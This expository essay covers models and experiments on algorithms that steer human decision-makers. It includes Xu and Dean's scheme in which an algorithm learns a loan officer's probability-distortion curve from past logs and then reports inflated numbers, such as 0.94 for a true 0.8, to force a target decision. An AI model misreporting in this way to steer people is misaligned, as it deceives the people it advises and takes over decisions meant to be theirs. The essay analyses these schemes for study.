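# When algorithms can steer strategic human decision-makers: models, experiments and limits

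## Games, information and what it means to control a choice

Algorithmic steering means using an algorithm to get a person to make a particular choice while that person keeps the formal power to decide. Courts, hospitals and lenders already give staff software that scores cases or recommends decisions, and developers mostly train it to predict accurately. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) asked what would happen if developers trained such software to control the final decision instead. The answer depends on what the algorithm can do, what it has learned about the person, and whether the person works out how it behaves. Economists and computer scientists study such questions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

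A single loan application can illustrate the concepts. A lender earns a fee on every loan and then sells the loan, so it has designed an algorithm to win as many approvals as possible. The loan officer who makes the decision is accountable for loans that go bad and wants to approve only applicants who are likely enough to repay.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and moving first

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a game as consisting of players, their available strategies and their payoffs. The players here are the algorithm and the officer. A strategy specifies what a player does at every point where it has to choose. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. The algorithm's payoff is the score that the lender programmed it to maximise. Each player's payoffs have their own scale, so a payoff of 1 for the officer can't be compared with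 a payoff of 1 for the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm also assigns the staff who follow up on late payments, and the officer thinks this applicant is a safe risk only with follow-up. The algorithm gets two points for an approval and one for leaving the staff free. The officer gets one point for approving with follow-up or rejecting without it, and nothing otherwise. In each cell, the algorithm's payoff comes first.

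| | Officer rejects | Officer approves |
|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Follow-up | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The numbers come from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016); the loan is an illustration. Suppose both players choose at the same time. A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. The algorithm's best response is always no follow-up, which gives it 1 rather than 0 if the officer rejects and 3 rather than 2 if the officer approves. The officer can see this, and the best response to no follow-up is to reject, so both players end with 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. It is the only equilibrium in this game, and it is a poor result, because follow-up with approval would double the algorithm's score without lowering the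 officer's. Other games have several equilibria, and then the concept does not determine which one the players will reach.

If the algorithm moves first, the game becomes a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader fixes a move, and the follower sees it before choosing. If the algorithm fixes no follow-up, the officer rejects and the algorithm gets 1. If it fixes follow-up, the officer approves and the algorithm gets 2. So it fixes follow-up, even though that was never its best response when both chose at once. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader makes its best move given that the follower will best respond.

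The gain comes from commitment, which Conitzer says requires that the leader be unable to back out and that the follower see the commitment before acting. Announcing follow-up would not be enough, because the algorithm could release the staff after the approval and score 3. The officer would foresee this and reject. A lender can easily write a rule into software, but the officer seldom gets to read the code, and the lender can later replace it.

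The algorithm can do even better by committing to follow up on 51 percent of loans, drawn at random, with the officer unable to tell which ones before deciding. Approving is then worth 0.51 to the officer and rejecting 0.49, so the officer approves. The algorithm averages 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49, and this average approaches 2.5 as the follow-up rate falls toward 50 percent. The officer responds optimally to the algorithm's steering but still gets only about half the payoff from simultaneous play.

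Leading is no advantage in a game like rock-paper-scissors if the leader must commit to a single predictable move. Conitzer reports that if the leader can instead commit to a lottery over moves, the best commitment leaves the leader at least as well off as a Nash equilibrium would, given suitable assumptions about how the follower breaks ties. The algorithm can also be the follower. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users as leaders and the algorithm as the follower.

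### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

Ignoring follow-up, suppose the officer is unsure only about the true state, which is whether the applicant will repay. Of every 100 similar applicants, 60 repay, so the officer starts with a prior belief of 0.6. For the officer, a repaid loan is worth 1 point, a default is worth −3, and a rejection is worth 0. If the officer believes the applicant will repay with probability p, approving has an expected value of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. Because 0.6 is below that threshold, the officer rejects everyone unless more information is available.

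Now the algorithm shows a "low risk" flag for 80 percent of the applicants who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior belief, the belief held after seeing the evidence. In the two-hypothesis form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), it reads:

P(repay | flag) = P(repay) × P(flag | repay) / [P(repay) × P(flag | repay) + P(default) × P(flag | default)]

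For an applicant with the flag, the posterior is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8, and the officer approves. For an applicant without it, the posterior is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.3, and the officer rejects. Sixty applicants in 100 get the flag, so the average posterior is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which equals the prior. The two are always equal for someone who reasons by Bayes' rule. Information can spread beliefs out but cannot raise them on average, which limits what disclosure can achieve.

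The lender in this example wants every loan approved. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, considers milder conflicts, such as when a bank manager is more cautious than a profit-maximising algorithm. Each side has a cutoff, the believed chance of repayment at which it switches from rejecting to approving a loan. With cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.75, the two would disagree only about applicants whose chance of repaying lies between those numbers.

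### The means of influence

An algorithm can influence the officer through the messages it sends, the information it discloses under a fixed rule, the options it leaves open, the payments it makes, and its own moves in the game.

The least demanding way for an algorithm to influence a choice is to send a message, such as a score or a recommendation. Economists call this cheap talk when nothing binds the algorithm to a rule for choosing the message. In the lending example, an algorithm that gains from every approval will flag every applicant, so the flag carries no information. A loan officer who understands this keeps the prior belief of 0.6 and rejects the application.

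A disclosure rule that the lender fixes in advance and cannot alter avoids that problem. If the algorithm flags every applicant who would repay and half of those who would not, the posterior probability of repayment after a flag is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, just enough for approval (flagging slightly fewer bad risks makes approval strictly better). The officer then approves 80 applicants in 100. No disclosure rule can achieve more, because the officer's beliefs must average 0.6 and each approval requires a belief of at least 0.75, so the share approved cannot exceed 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. Bergemann and Morris, in *Information design*, describe the field as the study of how far providing information can, by itself, influence behaviour. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study algorithms that, instead of flagging a case, pick a few true facts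 about it to show the decision-maker. Such an algorithm cannot misstate a fact, but a designer with different aims could still mislead by leaving out the most relevant ones.

The algorithm can also restrict the officer's choices instead of the officer's information. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) prove in *Persuasion Meets Delegation* that, under general assumptions, the two design problems are mathematically equivalent, since swapping the roles of facts and decisions translates each into the other. For the same people with the same payoffs, however, the outcomes differ. In an adaptation of their example, an officer sets the size of a loan between 0 and 1 and wants it to match the borrower's capacity, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. If the algorithm reveals only whether capacity is above or below 1/3, the officer lends 2/3 or 1/6, the midpoints of the two ranges.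 If the officer knows the capacity but may lend only 1/6 or 2/3, the officer switches to the larger loan at a capacity of 5/12, halfway between the permitted sizes. A borrower with capacity between 1/3 and 5/12 therefore gets the larger loan under the first scheme and the smaller one under the second.

Having fewer options can also help the person choosing. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people took part in a study using a wildfire-fighting game. Participants who chose from a subset of moves selected by an AI agent did about 30 percent better than those who played alone, and over 2 percent better than the agent itself.

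Payment changes what a choice is worth. At a belief of 0.6, the officer expects to lose 0.6 points by approving, so a bonus of that value secures approval of every applicant without any disclosure. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2019) shows that high enough payments make any scheme of recommendations worth following. If a point costs the lender one fee, 100 approvals bring in 100 fees but cost 60 in bonuses, leaving 40, whereas the flag brought in 80 at no cost.

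Finally, the algorithm's own moves can change the officer's best response, as follow-up did in the payoff table. The algorithm can also commit to a policy, a rule that sets its move based on the officer's move, so that the officer has to consider how it will react. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg game.

A designer who controls several of these levers may use each differently than if it were the only one. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) analyses a seller who controls both what buyers learn about how much they value a product and the menu of qualities and prices. A seller who controls only the information may do best by telling buyers everything, and one who controls only the menu may do best by offering finely graded options. A revenue-maximising seller who controls both always withholds some information and offers fewer distinct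 items.

### Full control, average influence and the person who catches on

Xu and Dean say that an algorithm has full control when, for every case, some available recommendation produces exactly its target decision. One of their examples is a loan manager who underweights high probabilities. If the algorithm reports an applicant's true 0.8 chance of repaying, the manager acts as if it were 0.67. To make the manager act on 0.8, the algorithm can report 0.94.

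Experiments usually measure a shift in the average or median action, which is weaker than control over one person's choice. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had 20 people play a continuous game against a machine. As the machine adapted faster, the group's median actions moved from the Nash equilibrium to a Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader. This is good evidence that the machine's behaviour changes what people do, and the theory predicted where they would end up. But the median can match the prediction while individuals' actions vary around it, so the result does not show that a machine could get a particular person to take a chosen action.

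The loan manager who hears 0.94 is a fixed-rule decision-maker, someone who keeps turning advice into decisions in the same way when the algorithm changes its advice. A strategic decision-maker anticipates or learns how the algorithm behaves and responds in their own interest. In the flag example, an officer who approves anyone with a flag, regardless of what the flag now means, will approve all 100 applicants once the algorithm flags them all. A strategic officer approves 80 if the lender can commit to a disclosure rule, and none if it cannot.

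Guo and Spiess make a closely related distinction between naive and sophisticated readers. The naive reader takes the highlighted facts at face value, while the sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose them. The naive reader applies Bayes' rule to the facts shown but is still a fixed-rule decision-maker, because this reader's conclusions do not depend on the selection rule. Guo and Spiess suggest that real people may mix the two approaches. The distinction matters even when the designer and reader want the same thing, because a highlighting rule that is optimal for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones.

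### Desirable by whose standard

"Optimal", "ideal" and "desirable" always mean so by someone's standard. Xu and Dean are explicit about this in their strategic model, where the ideal decision is ideal "in the eyes of the algorithm", which in practice means its designer's. The flag example has at least three candidates: the lender that designed the algorithm, the officer who decides, and the applicants who live with the result. For 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay:

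| What the officer learns | Loans approved | Officer's points | Good borrowers refused | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Flag for 80% of repayers, 30% of others | 60 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Flag for all repayers, half of others | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The truth | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The lender prefers the third row. In that row the officer does no better than with no information, despite reading the flag correctly and choosing well every time. Applicants who would repay do equally well in the last two rows. It is arguable whether the loan helped the 20 who default in the third row.

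The designer's standard is not always the worst of the three. Xu and Dean describe an officer who is unjustifiably lenient towards applicants of his own racial group, and an algorithm that lowers those applicants' scores to cancel the favouritism. Other applicants would have reason to welcome this, though the officer would not. Xu and Dean worry that a lender could present a secretly manipulative system as a decision aid and get what it wanted, while the officer kept signing the decisions and taking the blame.

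## Advising a judge or loan officer who follows a fixed rule

Good recommendations do not always lead to good decisions. Xu and Dean cite a study of antidepressant choice in which clinicians who saw machine-learning recommendations did no better than clinicians who worked alone, and both groups did worse than the software. Xu and Dean propose modeling the person as part of the system. With a model of how someone turns recommendations into decisions, an algorithm can select the recommendation that leads to the desired decision.

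Their model has one algorithm and one decision-maker, whom they call the judge even when the job is lending. Each case has features x, such as an applicant's income, age and credit history. The algorithm sees all of them and computes the true state m without error. In this half of the model, m is also the decision the algorithm wants. It then recommends a value n. The person takes only some of the features into account, x′, and reaches a decision y by a rule g:

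y = g(n, x′)

Xu and Dean put m, n and y on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values favour the applicant or defendant. A sentence length or an interest rate can be rescaled to fit. Yes-or-no decisions also fit if the person approves whenever y passes a threshold. They are easier to control because the algorithm only has to get y onto the right side of the threshold.

### When some recommendation reaches the target

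For a given case, the algorithm can produce any decision in the range of g, which is the set of values g(n, x′) takes as the recommendation n varies from 0 to 1. The algorithm has full control in that case exactly when m is in this range, because only then is there an n it can recommend that gives g(n, x′) = m.

Suppose an officer's decision y is the average of the algorithm's recommendation n and the officer's own estimate of 0.3, so that y = 0.15 + 0.5n. Since n must be between 0 and 1, the algorithm can move the decision anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65. It can produce a decision of 0.6 by recommending 0.9. A decision of 0.8 would require a recommendation of 1.3, so the closest it can get is 0.65, by recommending 1.

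The range of decisions does not have to cover the whole scale. Xu and Dean give the example of a judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder. If the algorithm's objective is also a harsh sentence for every murder, it can still control this judge, because it never needs a decision the judge would refuse to make. It could not control the judge if its objective included leniency for some murder defendants.

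The decisions an algorithm can steer a person toward depend on the available recommendations as well as the person's stubbornness. Xu and Dean let the recommendation n take any value between 0 and 1, but they note that real tools may offer a short preset list. A tool that can display only "low", "medium" or "high" lets the algorithm reach at most three decisions for each x′.

### A rule that is a straight line in log odds

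Xu and Dean illustrate their results with a rule from psychology, which Richard Gonzalez and George Wu proposed in 1999 to describe how people distort probabilities. It uses odds, the ratio p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4. The logarithm of the odds is the logit. The rule is:

logit y = log δ(x′) + γ logit n

Without logarithms, the odds of the decision equal δ(x′) times the odds of the recommendation raised to the power γ. Here δ(x′) measures how favourably the person treats cases with features x′, and the slope γ measures how sharply they distinguish between recommendations. As *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* explains, a γ below 1 means that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, which is common, and a γ above 1 means the reverse. Xu and Dean compare a very low γ to a child's grasp of probability,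 in which everything between "certainly not" and "certainly" is "maybe".

The loan manager who treats a truthful 0.8 as 0.67 has γ = 0.5 and δ = 1. A recommendation of 0.8 has odds of 4. The manager's odds are the square root of that, 2, so the decision is 2/3. To raise the manager's odds to 4, the algorithm must recommend odds of 16, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

The same calculation works for any target. The algorithm rearranges the rule to logit n = [logit m − log δ(x′)] / γ, and exactly one recommendation satisfies it. The curve runs continuously from 0 to 1, so every target is in range. The slope determines how extreme the recommendation has to be. With δ = 1:

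| Decision wanted | Recommendation if γ = 1 | If γ = 0.5 | If γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.983 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.999999 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.9999999997 |

Xu and Dean let γ be any number from 0 to 1, including 0, and state that the algorithm always has full control under this rule. That is wrong at γ = 0, because the recommendation drops out of the equation and the person decides δ/(1 + δ) whatever the algorithm recommends (unless it recommends exactly 0 or 1, where the formula breaks down). Their proof needs g to rise strictly with n, which happens only when γ is above 0.

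A γ only slightly above 0 restores full control in theory but hardly in practice, as the last column of the table shows. Even at γ = 0.5, if the display rounds to whole percentages, the algorithm cannot obtain a decision between 0.91 and 1, because a recommendation of 99 percent produces 0.91 and a recommendation of 100 percent produces 1.

In Xu and Dean's second example, a judge making pretrial release decisions pays attention only to gender and is more lenient to women. They leave open whether the leniency is prejudice or reflects what the judge knows about the two groups on average. To get a decision of 0.4 for both a woman and a man who are equally deserving, the algorithm has to recommend 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. Xu and Dean draw the curves for women and men without giving their parameters, but γ = 0.5 with δ = 1.1 for women and 0.5 for men reproduces these numbers.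 With those values, a truthful recommendation of 0.4 for both would lead to decisions of about 0.47 for the woman and 0.29 for the man.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested a version of the loan correction on people. In the experiment, 175 online workers acted as loan officers, 35 for each of five ways of displaying a model's predictions. Each worker rated 20 loans from 1 to 5, could revise each rating after seeing the predicted chance of repayment, and won or lost up to ten cents a loan depending on the outcome. One display started with calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80 percent of the loans given an 80 percent chance of repayment were repaid. It then stretched those probabilities to offset the way people usually distort them, using a standard curve for Americans under which people treat a displayed 90 percent as about 79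 percent.

The workers' ratings correlated more strongly with the predictions when they saw stretched probabilities than when they saw calibrated ones, and a companion experiment with rain forecasts gave the same result. Calibration alone made little difference, and the workers reported similar trust in all the displays except one with randomised outcomes. So the correction pushes decisions in the direction the theory predicts. But a higher correlation does not mean that any rating landed on a chosen value. Nizri and colleagues also used one curve for everybody, whereas controlling a particular officer's decisions requires that officer's own curve.

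### Learning the rule from past decisions

An algorithm could estimate that curve from records of past cases that list the features, the recommendation and the decision. Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm is given the general form of the rule but not its parameters. The parameters are γ and a set of weights, β, that determine how much each feature in x′ raises or lowers the person's leniency.

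In log odds the rule is a straight line, so two points are enough to find its slope. Take two past applicants who looked identical to the manager, so that x′ and therefore δ were the same. The algorithm recommended 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other, and the manager decided 0.5 and 0.67. Subtracting one equation from the other removes δ:

γ = (logit 0.67 − logit 0.5) / (logit 0.8 − logit 0.5) = 0.69 / 1.39 = 0.5

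The algorithm can then substitute γ into either equation to get δ = 1. Each further combination of features gives another value of δ, from which the algorithm can work out the weighted sum of those features, because δ rises strictly with that sum. If the manager uses five features, the algorithm needs five cases whose feature lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. This is the main part of what Xu and Dean call the rank condition, which also requires that γ affected at least one decision. If every past recommendation was 0.5, its log odds were always 0, so the algorithm cannot infer γ from the records.

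Xu and Dean's independence condition requires the recommendations to vary in ways that the features in x′ do not account for. When log δ is a weighted sum of the features, the rule is an ordinary linear regression of logit y on the features and logit n, and the condition is that logit n must not itself be a weighted sum of those features. Suppose a judge has one level of leniency for women and another for men, and a tool has always recommended 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men. If women get better decisions, the records cannot show whether the judge favours women or is following the recommendations. For other rules, Xu and Dean compare how sensitive each decision is to γ and to the features, and require that the ratio of the two sensitivities not be a weighted sum of the features across cases.

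Xu and Dean show that truthful recommendations may already provide the necessary variation, without the designer adding random errors that lead to some bad decisions. A truthful algorithm bases its recommendation on all of x, while the person uses only x′. Two applicants who look the same to the person can therefore get different recommendations, which is enough to calculate the slope. If a lending officer attends only to gender, for example, the algorithm needs only data on past decisions for applicants of the same gender with different credit scores.

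A lender could thus run an honest decision aid for a year, estimate each officer's rule from the logs, and then start steering. The officer's limited attention is the reason for having the tool, and it also makes the rule possible to estimate. If an officer used every feature, matching cases would always come with matching truthful recommendations, so the comparison would be impossible.

An imperfect estimate of γ can still be useful. If the manager's γ is 0.5 but the algorithm estimates it at 0.6, the algorithm will recommend 0.91 to get a decision of 0.8, and the manager will decide 0.76. This is closer to the target than the 0.67 that a truthful recommendation would have produced.

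### Noise, the wrong curve and rules that drift

Xu and Dean call their results a "fundamental limit", a benchmark for what is possible when the algorithm knows the ideal decision exactly, the person has no private information and the rule contains no randomness. The assumption about private information matters because a loan officer who knows something the algorithm does not may have good reason to depart from its target.

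The third assumption conflicts with how people use advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people questions such as which city a photograph showed, then showed them advice and let them revise their answers. People changed their answers between 35 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the task. Someone who ignores the advice keeps their first answer whatever the algorithm recommends, so no recommendation can guarantee the target.

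The advice still influenced people on average. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of how people responded to the advice and used it to make the displayed confidence more extreme, with an adjustment that was linear in log odds on each side of 50 percent. In a test with new participants in Britain, final accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with the adjusted advice than with the original. The researchers acknowledge that the adjusted display can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

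When one decision leads to another, occasional lapses can do much more damage. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) model a person who follows the algorithm with some probability and otherwise does what they did before. For example, a risky treatment might be worth 10 points if the doctor follows it with the right second step and −100 if not, while a safe alternative is worth 5. An algorithm designed for perfect compliance recommends the risky treatment. But if the doctor takes the right second step only 90 percent of the time, the risky treatment is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so the safe alternative is better advice. They prove that ignoring even rare lapses can make the results arbitrarily worse than giving the person no advice.

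The curve itself may have the wrong shape. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 participants how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21, before and after an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs. Participants moved most when the recommendation contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. Under a rule that adds a fixed amount to the log odds of the first belief, they would have moved least when they started out nearly certain. Two rival rules predicted the average responses better than a flexible log-odds rule did.

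The experiment does not test Xu and Dean's curve directly, because the recommendation was one of two phrases rather than a number. Being told "Over 21" did not, on average, move people whose first belief was above about 0.62, so an algorithm with only those two phrases could not have raised a belief of 0.7 to 0.9. Xu and Dean's general condition for full control holds for any curve, but an algorithm that has fitted the wrong curve will choose the wrong recommendations. This risk is greatest when steering requires more extreme values than the past records contain.

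Even the right curve may change. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* describes a model of probability distortion in which the slope gets shallower as people become less certain of what they are perceiving, so a person's γ may differ between easy and hard cases. Experience can also change a person's rule. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes one model in which people agree with an algorithm more each time they use it, and another in which they rely on it less after each mistake they notice. Under either model, last year's records would give a misleading estimate of this year's rule.

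*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) provides experimental evidence of such a change. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They did this without AI before and after 100 trials in which they saw an AI's prediction following each judgment. They were far too certain at first, with slopes averaging about 0.29 on a log-odds scale where 1 means that stated certainty matches accuracy. After the trials with AI, the average rose to 0.55 among those who had seen cautious probabilities, but it barely moved among those who had seen the same AI's predictions as more extreme probabilities or as plain labels.

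These slopes describe people's own judgments, not their responses to advice, so they are only indirect evidence about γ. They suggest that the numbers an algorithm displays can change how a person uses probabilities. However, the cautious display caused that change, while the extreme display had little effect, and steering the loan manager requires exaggeration. A manager who tracks repayments may also notice that only 80 percent of the applicants rated at 94 percent repay, and may start to discount the numbers or ask why they are too high.

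### A second AI that the adviser cannot observe

Steering can also fail when the person's rule is stable and the adviser knows it exactly. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) consider an adviser, such as an employer's decision-support system, whose user may also consult a personal assistant like ChatGPT. The adviser can predict the assistant's answer, perhaps by asking it the same question, but does not know whether the user will consult it. The user takes a weighted average of the numbers they receive and does not try to infer the adviser's motives.

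Suppose a loan officer is inclined to lend $50,000, the adviser wants the loan to be $60,000, and the assistant would suggest $40,000. The officer takes a weighted average, giving the adviser's recommendation the same weight as the initial figure and the assistant's suggestion twice that weight. If the adviser recommends n thousand dollars, the officer lends (50 + n)/2 thousand without the assistant and (50 + n + 2 × 40)/4 thousand with it. To get a $60,000 loan, the adviser should therefore recommend $70,000 without the assistant and $110,000 with it.

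If the officer consults the assistant half the time, a recommendation of 78 minimises the average squared miss. The officer then lends 64 without the assistant and 52 with it, so the adviser misses the target in both cases. The adviser could hit the target if the officer always used the same averaging rule, but it has to give one recommendation for both rules.

Liu and Sinchaisri derive the smallest average squared miss that the adviser can achieve:

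p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] × (r − s)²

Here p is the chance of consultation, r is the adviser's target, s is the assistant's answer, and t is the assistant's weight divided by the combined weight of the adviser and the user's initial view. In the example, t is 1. The loss is zero when p is 0 or 1, because the adviser then knows which rule applies. In the example it is 40 when p is one half and peaks at about 44 when p is two thirds. The loss also grows with t, so the adviser loses more when users trust their assistants more, for instance because they believe the assistant knows their circumstances.

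Knowing for certain that the officer will consult the assistant restores the adviser's control only if the adviser can also predict the assistant's answer. In the example, the assistant's suggestion has half the total weight when the officer consults it, so an unexpected $10,000 change in the suggestion moves the loan by $5,000, and the adviser cannot correct for this in advance.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants as part of a university course. Participants played city managers, made an initial forecast, saw advice and forecast again. When advice from an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI" both appeared automatically, the final forecasts gave a weight of 0.37 to the enterprise AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to the participant's own initial forecast. In other rounds, participants had to type a code within seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They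 obtained it in 51 percent of rounds with a four-character code and 25 percent with a ten-character code. Over the ten rounds that required a code, 20 participants never obtained the advice and three always did. An adviser that learned who tends to consult an assistant would therefore be able to predict whether a given person will do so better than it could from the overall rate.

The last part of the game tested a simple form of steering. In some rounds, the enterprise AI's recommendation was wrong by as much as the personal AI's but in the opposite direction, so an equal average of the two would have been exactly right. Designing this advice required knowing the correct answer, which a real adviser rarely does. The average error was 24.9 with the offsetting advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice, on a scale that ran to 1,000, but the estimate of the difference was too imprecise to rule out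 no effect. Participants also gave weight to their own initial forecasts, which the offsetting advice did not take into account.

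## Advising a judge who knows the advice is meant to steer

The loan manager acts on an inflated 94 percent without asking why the number is so high. In the second half of their paper, Xu and Dean replace this manager with a strategic judge who considers why the number might be inflated.

The disagreement also has a different source. The algorithm corrected for the manager's misreading of probabilities, but the strategic judge reads them correctly and wants a different decision, like a loan officer who believes women should get more loans whatever their chance of repaying. Only the algorithm observes the true state m. Both sides know how far apart their preferences are, since the algorithm observes every feature the judge responds to. The judge updates a prior belief about m by Bayes' rule after reading the recommendation.

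### Taking turns

Xu and Dean begin with a version in which the judge and the algorithm take turns adjusting. They reuse the log-odds rule with γ = 1, but it now describes the decision the judge would choose if he or she knew the true state. With δ = 2, the judge wants the odds of the decision to be twice the odds of the true state, while the algorithm's target is a decision equal to the true state. If the true state is 0.5, its odds are 1, so the judge wants odds of 2, which correspond to a decision of 0.67, while the algorithm's target is 0.5.

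In round 1 the algorithm must report the true odds, and the judge doubles them. In round 2 the algorithm reports half the true odds, so the judge's doubling brings the decision back to 0.5. In round 3 the judge works out what the algorithm is doing and multiplies the reported odds by four, doubling them once to undo the halving and again to reach the preferred decision.

| Round | Who adjusts | Recommendation | Judge multiplies the odds by | Decision |
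|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Algorithm | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Judge | 0.33 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Algorithm | 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Judge | 0.20 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Algorithm | 0.11 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Judge | 0.11 | 16 | 0.67 |

The algorithm has full control in every even round and loses it as soon as the judge adjusts to its rule. Up to this point the advice is no less informative than before, because each true state still has its own recommendation and a judge who knows the rule can infer the state from it.

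But the adjustments push the recommendations toward 0. After its tenth adjustment, the algorithm reports the true odds divided by 1,024. A true state of 0.1 then produces a recommendation of 0.0001, and a true state of 0.5 produces 0.001. A display in whole percentages shows both as 0. In the limit, the algorithm recommends 0 for every state except exactly 1, so the judge learns almost nothing from a recommendation of 0. Meanwhile, the judge's rule approaches a step function, in which the judge decides 0 after a recommendation of 0 and 1 after anything higher.

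The two sides would not stay at that end point either. A judge who saw 0 in almost every case would do better to ignore it and always choose the average of their preferred decisions, which is about 0.61 if all true states are equally likely.

Xu and Dean assume that each side considers only the current round and learns the other's new rule exactly. They do not specify how a judge would detect the manipulation, though a judge could use repayment records to do so, as with the inflated 94 percent.

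### Why honest advice unravels into intervals

If both sides think ahead, they have no reason to go through these rounds one at a time. Xu and Dean therefore look for an equilibrium between the algorithm's recommendation rule and the judge's decision rule. They adapt the standard model of cheap talk from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver whose action affects both.

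The logic is easier to follow with a simpler preference than the log-odds rule. The algorithm's ideal decision is y = m and the judge's is y = m + b, where b is the preference gap. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual decision and its ideal.

If the algorithm told the truth about every case and the judge believed it, the judge would choose m + b. The algorithm could then do better by reporting m − b, because the judge would add b and choose m. So honesty is not a best response to a judge who trusts the algorithm. Using a code instead of plain numbers doesn't help. As long as each state has its own recommendation, the judge can decode it, and the algorithm gains by sending the recommendation for a slightly lower state.

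Vague advice can still inform a judge who knows it is meant to steer. Suppose two decisions, u and a higher one v, both occur in equilibrium. The algorithm prefers whichever is closer to its ideal decision, m, so it steers toward u when m is below their midpoint and toward v when m is above it. The states that lead to any one decision therefore form an interval, and the judge learns from the recommendation which interval contains the true state.

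The decisions must also be at least 2b apart. If s is the point halfway between u and v, every state that leads to v is at or above s. The judge adds b to the average of those states, so v is at least s + b and therefore at least 2b above u. A scale of length 1 has room for only a limited number of decisions with that spacing, so the number of intervals is finite.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form for a much wider class of preferences. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) replaces the original proof, which contained incorrect statements, but the theorem was right. Under Xu and Dean's log-odds preferences, the judge and the algorithm agree when the true state is 0 or 1. With δ = 2, their preferred decisions are 0.17 apart at a true state of 0.5 but less than 0.01 apart at 0.01. Xu and Dean therefore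 apply the theorem only to states away from 0 and 1.

### A worked case

Let m be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let a₁, a₂ and so on mark the cuts between intervals. A judge who learns that m lies between two neighbouring cuts expects it to be at the midpoint, and adds b:

yᵢ = (aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + b

If m falls exactly on the cut aᵢ, the algorithm must be indifferent between reporting the interval below and the interval above. Otherwise it would misreport cases near the cut. So the cut must be equally far from the two decisions:

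aᵢ − [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + b] = [(aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2 + b] − aᵢ

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives:

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) − 4b

Each interval is narrower by 4b than the one below it. Mark Dean (2017) derives the same rule in his lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (he is not the Dean who wrote with Xu). The judge's extra b moves the lower decision closer to the cut and the higher decision farther from it, so the lower interval has to be wider to compensate. The pattern also reflects credibility, because the algorithm's objective always favors a lower decision than the judge's does. A high recommendation works against that objective, so it can be fairly precise and still be believed. A low recommendation could serve the objective even when a higher one would be accurate, so the judge can believe it only if it is vague.

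With N intervals, the top one is 1/N − 2b(N − 1) wide. This width must be positive, so N(N − 1) must be less than 1/(2b). At b = 0.05 that limit is 10, so three intervals are possible (3 × 2 = 6) but four are not (4 × 3 = 12). The three widths are 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, so the cuts are at 0.533 and 0.867.

| True state | Judge's decision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.533 | 0.317 |
| 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.750 |
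| 0.867 to 1 | 0.983 |

The judge's decision exactly matches the algorithm's target only when the true state is 0.317, 0.75 or 0.983. In every other case the decision differs from the target, even though the algorithm has perfect information about the true state and the judge's preferences.

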